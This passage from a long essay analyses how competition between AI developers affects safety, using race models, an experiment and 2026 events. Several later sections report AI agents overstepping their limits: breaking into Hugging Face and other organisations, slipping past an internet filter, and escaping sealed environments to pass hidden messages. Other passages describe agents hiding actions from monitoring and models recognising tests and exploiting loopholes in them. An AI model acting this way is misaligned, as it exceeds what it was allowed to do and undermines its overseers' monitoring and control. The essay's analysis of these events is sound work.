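| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race regardless, each does better by racing. A firm can't escape this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow with distance from the threshold, and compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

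A hazard that is low for the firms may still be very high for everyone else. At 3 per cent a year, two racing firms have about a one in four chance of causing a disaster within ten years, yet they would still race because they consider only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, racing gains firms less ground over pacing, so the cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 per cent. Firms facing a hazard of 10 per cent then move from the middle region into the one where only pacing survives. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, an equilibrium with racing can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

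### Why a leader might wait for its rival

Firms are rarely equally advanced. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and the follower is one year of full-speed work behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader advances at speed *g*. The follower's racing is harmless because it is still below the threshold. It catches up in two years, and then both firms pace.

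In the example, this is worth 8.4 years of current profit to the leader, compared with 6.7 if both raced from the start. The leader gives up its advantage in return for a safe market. But it must believe the follower will stop at the threshold. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting two years is worth only 6.1, so it will race at once.

A larger lead makes waiting less attractive to the leader, who has more to lose and must wait longer. With these numbers, a leader more than about 2.7 years of work ahead would rather race. An incumbent that buys or overtakes a challenger may end up with a lead that large. In the basic race model, a wide gap made the leader more careful, but here it can make the leader less willing to slow down.

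Firms that are already past the threshold have to stop completely while safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. In the example, two evenly matched firms would both stop if safety could catch up in less than about 3.2 years. Otherwise they would race, because the danger during the wait would take away too much of the benefit of stopping. Pacing therefore becomes harder to start the longer firms delay it.

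Firms that cooperate won't necessarily choose safety, either. Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing beyond the threshold while the other waits. In their numerical example, both firms gain more from this than from pacing, although it exposes them to disaster. The result relies on profits that can grow exponentially without limit, so real companies probably wouldn't find the arrangement so attractive. It does show that an agreement to hold back must limit danger as well as rivalry.

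### When rivals can't see each other's progress

A firm can't respond to a rival's progress until it sees it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that a system stays inside the company for a fixed period before release, during which the rival can't observe it and it brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before its rival notices. If the delay is one year and *g* is 0.5, the lead is half a year of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing too, but it never closes the gap because it can't go faster than full speed.

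The longest delay at which pacing survives rises with the hazard. In the example, it is six months at a hazard of 5.5 per cent, one year at 6 per cent and about 5.8 years at 10 per cent. Pacing would therefore survive a delay of seven months, as long as OpenAI's wait with GPT-4, at 6 per cent but not at 5.5. Pacing fails at every delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Above the upper cutoff it survives at every delay, because a developer wouldn't benefit from racing even if its rival never responded.

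Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who works inside the company could shorten the delay by reporting internal progress before release. They may understate the value of such reports, because they assume that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster. A company that uses a powerful system for its own research faces some of the danger long before releasing it.

Faster information doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival followed. If news travels fast, the firms stop soon after they would have with perfect information.

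They then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In their illustrative example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can both stop at an agreed date. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, neither stops, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will quickly see this and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is poor, unless it cuts the average delay below about 0.6.

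### What another month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan's model has any number of labs, *N*, and no safety threshold. It follows them through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab uses a constant share of it for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

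Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. But it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous system in use. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which *H* falls for each extra month the labs take. At the speed of three racing labs, *V* is 0.083, or 8.3 per cent. If all three labs took one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

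Each lab keeps a business worth *B* if there is no catastrophe, and the prize for commercial leadership is worth Π. With *N* labs, the prize is a share π = Π/(Π + *NB*) of everything they have at stake. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by *e*^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. The labs discount the future at a rate *r* per month.

Now suppose that all the labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its own research causes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*. The lab loses *r* because its profits arrive a month later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. A level lab wins with probability 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers this by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The lab accepts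 the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The hurdle is much lower under a common rule that moves all the labs together, because the labs then count the whole of *V* and none gains or loses ground on the others. They accept another month whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets the discount rate *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With three labs, the racing hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Ordinary discounting contributes 0.25 points, and the hazard externality adds another 0.5, because each lab ignores the two-thirds of the catastrophe risk from its own speed that falls on the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

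### From two labs to four

Each additional lab makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because every lab then bears a smaller share of the risk it creates and has one more rival it could take the prize from.

| Case | Hurdle, per cent a month | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
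| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, with a lottery for the prize | 0.75 | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the best one for the labs, not for society. It cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. The takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the labs finish with almost 3,000 times their starting amount. It is hard to believe that investors would pay for such growth while the labs did almost no capability research. Gan also calculates a more modest rule, which is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

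The contest and the hazard externality make each other worse. If the prize were awarded by lottery, so that a lab gained nothing by arriving early, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If the contest stayed but each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The contest therefore explains about 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 per cent if the externality is removed first. Gan reports the average, 65 per cent.

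### When one lab slows down alone

Gan finds that if one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the first lab cuts its research only to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 per cent. Limiting all three labs to 10 per cent would lower it to 52 per cent.

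The rivals slow down a little because a lab that has almost dropped out is easier to beat. But when the race is nearly level, they slow down only if the prize is large compared with the business that each lab keeps, and they speed up if it is small. At Gan's chosen values, a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, because every lab would gain by speeding up from the coordinated pace. An agreement that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not lower the hurdle either. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't punish a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model, the threat of a renewed race can make firms keep such a promise without any law. Gan's pessimism about promises is therefore most convincing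 where labs can't observe each other's research or can't react in time. His one-sided figures are also of little use for judging a temporary slowdown meant to test whether others will follow.

### If labs published every finding at once

In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they publish every capability finding immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so extra research by one lab speeds up every lab equally, and each lab has a 1/*N* chance of winning the prize whatever it does.

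Publication removes the hazard externality too. When *N* labs contribute equally to the shared frontier, a small increase in one lab's research moves the frontier 1/*N* as far as the same increase by all of them would. The lab therefore gets 1/*N* of the gain from arriving earlier and faces 1/*N* of the extra hazard. The fractions cancel, which leaves *V* = *r*, the same condition as under a common rule.

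Copying after a delay has a much weaker effect, because the measured delays of four to eight months still give the leader a better chance of winning. By Gan's formula, a lab four months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 40 per cent of the time and one eight months ahead wins 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level. Even under a publication rule, labs could keep some research private, and a country that forced its own labs to publish might slow them down while helping competitors abroad.

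*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same incentive for a narrower purpose. It proposes that companies devote perhaps 25 per cent of their computing power to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company would have little reason to use this computing power to improve its models, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies may keep their most advanced code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

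These results seem to contradict the basic race model, where information usually raises the risk, because the models deal with different kinds of information. In the basic model, a team learns only how capable its rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model, a firm can see when its rival speeds up and respond, which deters the rival from speeding up. Gan's labs receive the findings themselves, so there is no lead left to compete for. A company that announces an impressive test score but keeps the method secret gives its rivals only the first kind of information. They learn how far behind they are, but not how to catch up or how fast the company is moving now.

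### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan took both the 18 months and the 75 per cent for three labs from AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that three labs would do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if three labs race at this speed, and what would follow for two labs, four labs or a common rule, but it can't show that three labs would race this fast.

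Those other results change considerably with the inputs. If an early arrival counted half as much in the contest, three labs would take 29 months and face a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest would then explain 44 per cent of the difference on average. With these changes, competing labs still go faster than a common rule would allow, but the claim that the prize is the main reason no longer holds.

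Both models also assume that time makes AI safer. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. Gan inferred this rate from AI Futures Project's guess that a system of safety assessments could lower the risk to about 40 per cent, but applied the guess to a twelve-month pause. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and they would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

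Gan fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of computing power because customers bring the labs no revenue in the model, so a lab free to choose would move its customers' share into safety. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 per cent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the risk is about 4 per cent with the same safety share. The comparison suggests that extra safety work can't replace a limit on speed, but it leaves out labs that choose more safety because customers or regulators demand it.

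Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume that safety progress does not depend on anything the firms do. This assumption matters most for their claim that pacing can sustain itself. If safety researchers need to study the newest models, slowing capabilities would slow safety as well. In the earlier example, halving *g* to 0.25 raises the lower cutoff from 5 to 7.5 per cent a year, so firms facing a hazard of 6 per cent could no longer sustain pacing. Firms could also try to raise *g* by paying for safety research. But a higher threshold would protect both firms, so each would have a reason to let the other pay.

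## What an experiment and the developers' conduct show

The race models predict what developers would do if each calculated correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple race and recorded what they did.

### A race played for money

Each participant played a company and competed online against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, bringing 2.4 units if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 respectively for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player who had gone further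 won a prize of 100, and players who finished level shared it.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

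These rules strongly tempted players to be slightly less careful than their rival. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe.

| The player chooses | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe every time | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize instead of half of it, and was worth making even at the highest risk. Players also had a reason to match a rival who always chose Unsafe. A player who always chose Safe against such a rival would lose and earn about 5. One who also always chose Unsafe would earn an expected 27 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, though only about 7 at 90 per cent.

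Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But the groups at 60 and 90 per cent behaved almost identically, and the choice of gamble had no statistically significant link to how often players chose Unsafe.

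The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how these players behaved. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). So the size of the risk probably did matter when it was small enough. But this group played months after the others had started, and some other difference between the groups could have contributed.

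### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round onward. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When a player had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. If there were no real effect, a result this strong would appear about twice in a thousand experiments.

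The statistical model the researchers registered in advance gives weaker support. It puts the multiple at about 1.3, with a 5.7 per cent chance of so strong a result if there were no effect, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. However, the model gives each pair its own baseline. Because two players influence each other from the start, that baseline may include some of what one player learned from the other, as if it were a fixed feature of the pair.

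The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of advantage reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of falling behind is hard to measure partly because Unsafe choices put a player ahead. Reckless players are therefore often in front, which hides any tendency to grow reckless when behind.

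The experiment offers fairly good evidence that an incumbent that has fallen behind a challenger would respond to the challenger's recklessness, but only slight evidence that it would become reckless merely because it was losing.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to adopt whichever strategies earn the most. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, choosing Unsafe every time did best. At 60 per cent, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy. The real players showed no such difference between 60 and 90 per cent. The simulation fits the real players best when earnings have very little influence on its members' choices and random changes of strategy are common. The researchers chose the strategies after studying the data, so the fit is not an independent test.

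In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. This difference matters more than the small prizes or the anonymous players. People might take more care when others could suffer, or less when others share the harm, and we can't tell from this game which. Every player also had a rival, so the results show how people behave in a race but not how much of their risk-taking the race caused. Some players would presumably have chosen Unsafe even if they had been alone, because it paid more in every round whatever the rival did.

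### Races between structural biologists

Science offers better evidence on that question, because researchers face strong competition on some projects and little on others. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

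The archive records how well each team did its work, separately from how important the protein was. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures into one index: how detailed the experimental data were, how well the proposed structure fitted data the team had set aside for checking, and how many of its bond angles were physically unlikely. The archive calculates or validates these figures itself, so a team can't improve them by careful presentation.

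Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team was about being beaten, so they used facts known before a team began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They compared projects near the top of this ranking with projects near the bottom. Those near the top were over 60 per cent more likely to end in a race between two teams. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

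Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly affects how hard a protein is to work on, reduced the gap by only about a tenth, so any extra difficulty of promising proteins probably doesn't explain most of it. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations between projects led by the same scientist, so it seems unlikely to come only from careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins.

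The most persuasive comparison uses publicly funded groups that were set up to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had much less interest in being first, and published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other teams. Their work was about as good as other teams' on unpromising proteins and better on promising ones. From this comparison, Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the original gap to competition, which they consider a conservative estimate. They assume that any hidden difficulty in promising proteins affects both kinds of group equally.

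They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine that a competitor was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that there was almost certainly none. Those with a competitor said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting the work, a fall of 3.4 per cent on an index of six kinds of check. The fall was between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones. Only about a tenth of the scientists who received the survey completed it, and people don't always do what they say they would. But the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the differences can't be because competitive projects were harder or attracted a different kind of scientist.

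This is the strongest evidence here that competition reduces care, and it supports the main assumption of the race models. The scientists, like the staff of an AI company, were skilled professionals with reputations to protect, and they still hurried. The two cases differ in how far mistakes can be corrected afterwards. When a team published a poor structure, others usually improved it later, and most of the lost quality was recovered at a cost that Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Developers can also repair many faults in an AI system after release, but releasing a better version would not undo a catastrophe.

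### Reports of shorter testing

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, and the experts considered competition between AI developers one of the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss would count as a catastrophe. With practical safety measures in place, the average estimate fell below 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, which may rest partly on press reports about how developers behave.

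The most specific reports concern the time OpenAI allows for testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week and that staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. It announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

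In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days to do so. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months for that model and discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months in. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. After OpenAI released o3 that month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

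OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient, which could be true. A company that releases several models a year, each a modest improvement on the last, may also need less time to test each one than OpenAI needed for GPT-4. But testing had become harder in the meantime. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Automation helps least with this problem, because a person has to notice that the model has recognized the test.

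Between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI gained several close rivals and cut its testing time from months to days or weeks. A race could explain the shorter testing, but so could improved methods and more frequent releases, and nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to tell how much each contributed. The testers' accounts of pressure are still some evidence, since they saw the decisions being made, although unhappy testers are more likely to speak to newspapers.

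### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Written policies are firmer evidence than anonymous testimony because anyone can read them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents explain how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most are voluntary, and some depend on what other developers do.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

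Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less explicit, but said that its measures would protect society effectively only if other developers provided similar protection.

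The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, a second developer that refuses the same help prevents little harm and loses some customers. But the reasoning is weaker for other dangers. A system that might escape its developer's control adds its own risk, however many similar systems already exist. And if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. In the experiment, following such a clause would correspond to the strategy of starting with Safe and then copying the rival.

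The clauses show that companies expected competition to put pressure on their standards and wanted room to respond, but not that any company has lowered a safeguard for this reason. OpenAI's clause may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after a serious incident that summer.

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

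Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors were racing ahead. This is an unusually clear case, because the documented decision and the stated reason both point to competition. A company may give the most respectable of several reasons, and Anthropic also had investors who would not have welcomed a pause. But they would have objected mainly because customers could go elsewhere, so this motive also comes from competition.

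The new condition resembles the basic race model, in which a front-runner can take more care when its lead is larger. But leads between the top developers were short in 2026 and the leader often changed, so a company that would pause only from a clear lead might rarely be able to keep the promise to pause.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work within seven months of that change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly.

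| Developer and date | What it stopped | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | The three breaches |
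| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced in the September reports | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which agents practise acting on their own, by trial and error. OpenAI detailed its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it.

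The September pause is the best documented. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then the rest of the work in the table. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

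OpenAI restarted on 1 October, with internet access blocked. If the escape happened on 20 September, the episode lasted eleven days. According to NDTV, the company resumed both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have delayed OpenAI's customers more than its own research. A model that goes beyond its permitted tasks can do harm inside a company as well as outside it, so holding back a public release removes only part of the danger.

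OpenAI did use the time to make repairs. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape the sealed-off machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have had no contact. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws its agents found, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. This modestly supports the assumption, common to the models of pacing, that extra time makes AI safer. A pause of days was enough to find and fix specific weaknesses, although these were in the systems used to contain the models, not in the models' behaviour.

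Outsiders did not decide when the work was safe to restart. A day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, the reviewers had found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since closed every gap that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

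How much restraint these pauses required depends on how much the developers stood to lose. Leading developers have mostly been four to eight months ahead of their followers. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, and eleven days is less than a tenth. Engineers could presumably continue other work during the pauses, including preparing the next run. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. The pauses show that a leading developer will stop for a short time after a visible failure, but not whether it would stop for long enough to lose its lead.

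A purely commercial company might have done the same. Agents that break into other firms expose their developer to lawsuits, frighten business customers and invite regulation, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to contain them quickly. The race models describe a different danger, one that gives no warning customers would notice. OpenAI came closest to showing restraint over that kind of danger when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It reportedly acted on its own test results, before any customer had used the model, and gave up sales to do so. But it had just had two months of embarrassing incidents, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been a large commercial risk.

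### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

A company can stop on its own after an incident, but a general slowdown requires its rivals to slow down too, and in September 2026 some of the people in charge began to say so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

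The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models on its own because of safety and security concerns.

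Altman's promise is a small example of a company copying a rival's caution. In the experiment, players who saw a rival choose Unsafe tended to do the same, which also means a rival's Safe choice made another Safe choice more likely. But the step Altman copied, letting evaluators inside the company, takes some staff time and gives up some secrecy without obliging the company to slow down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to develop at a particular speed, and Amodei's proposal for coordination asked companies to do so only together.

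Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the evaluators could still make later promises about speed easier to believe, because rivals would hear of a breach sooner. How well this works will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell. METR and Redwood's trial review is somewhat encouraging, because they found serious weaknesses and published them, but months later they still had not confirmed the repairs.

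The American government showed little interest in slowing AI developers down. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump promised at the same time never to "stifle" AI. A few days later he named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported.

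An accord like this could improve safety if auditors found problems that the companies had missed or preferred to ignore, but it sets no limit on speed. The six companies also gave up little by signing, and all of them could gain from appearing responsible and from showing that they didn't need a stricter law. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if safety and speed conflicted. An auditor's objection that delayed a profitable model would be better evidence.

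### How far competition explains this conduct

The shortened tests, the abandoned pledge, the pauses and the essay don't show how careful developers are overall, because these cases reached the public in different ways. Companies announce their pauses because restraint reflects well on them, but the public hears of a skipped test only when somebody leaks it. This makes developers look more careful than they are. Press coverage has the opposite effect, because journalists look for lapses and a company that quietly takes an extra month over a safety check makes no news. Nobody knows which distortion is larger.

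The cases also differ in how directly they bear on competition. Anthropic's removal of its pledge is the most informative, because the company gave its competitors as the reason. The clauses on rivals come next, since they name competition as a reason for lowering safeguards but may never have been used. The evidence that testing times changed is fairly good, but the evidence of the cause is weaker. The pauses are the least informative about competition, because they followed incidents that would have forced even a careful company with no rivals to stop, perhaps for longer.

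Nobody can make that last comparison directly, because no one has seen OpenAI or Anthropic develop the same model without rivals. The closest example is Google, which held back LaMDA while it had no serious competitor, then released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. But much else had changed by then, including what the public expected of chatbots.

Hill and Stein got around this problem by comparing the same scientist's work on proteins that attracted different amounts of competition, and by finding groups that cared less about being first. Researchers could try something similar with AI developers. A company that releases several models a year will have close competition for some of them and little for others. If its testing were consistently shorter when a rival was about to release something similar, and the models were otherwise alike, that would be good evidence of competitive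 pressure. The study would need to know when each model finished training, when outside testers got access to it, when the company released it, and whether a test result changed the release date.

Developers publish some of this now, but not in a form that allows a fair comparison. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could easily record all of it. They could also record what managers knew at the time about their rivals' plans, which scientists working from public archives have to guess.

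## Whether fewer developers would be safer

If competition makes developers less careful, having fewer of them might make AI safer, and an incumbent could use this argument to defend buying its challengers. The argument works only if the purchase removes a competitor, the remaining developers gain larger leads, they use those leads to work on safety, and the owner of the leading system is competent and willing to make it safe. If each of these four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

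### Whether a purchase removes a competitor

Some purchases strengthen one competitor without removing another. SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which left SpaceX better equipped but didn't change the number of developers of leading models.

Even when a developer does disappear, the race can become closer. In the basic race model with µ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent if three developers have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and everyone knows this. If the second developer buys the third and together they reach 0.7, the gap between the top two shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

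Consolidation could still reduce risk if the front-runner did the buying. In this example, buying the runner-up would widen the gap to 0.5 and lower the risk to 50 per cent. But the companies keenest to buy have often been those that had fallen behind, such as SpaceX with Cursor and Meta with its approach to Safe Superintelligence. Competition authorities would also be most likely to block the purchase that helps most here, because it would join the two strongest developers.

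### Whether the remaining developers keep a larger lead

When an incumbent buys a challenger, a new one can take its place. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI's creation, and Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

But new companies need time to catch up. OpenAI started almost two years after the DeepMind sale and took another seven years to release ChatGPT. A start-up today can learn from published work, but it needs far more computing power to reach the frontier than OpenAI did in its early years. So a purchase gives the buyer only a temporary lead, but that lead might still be long enough to matter.

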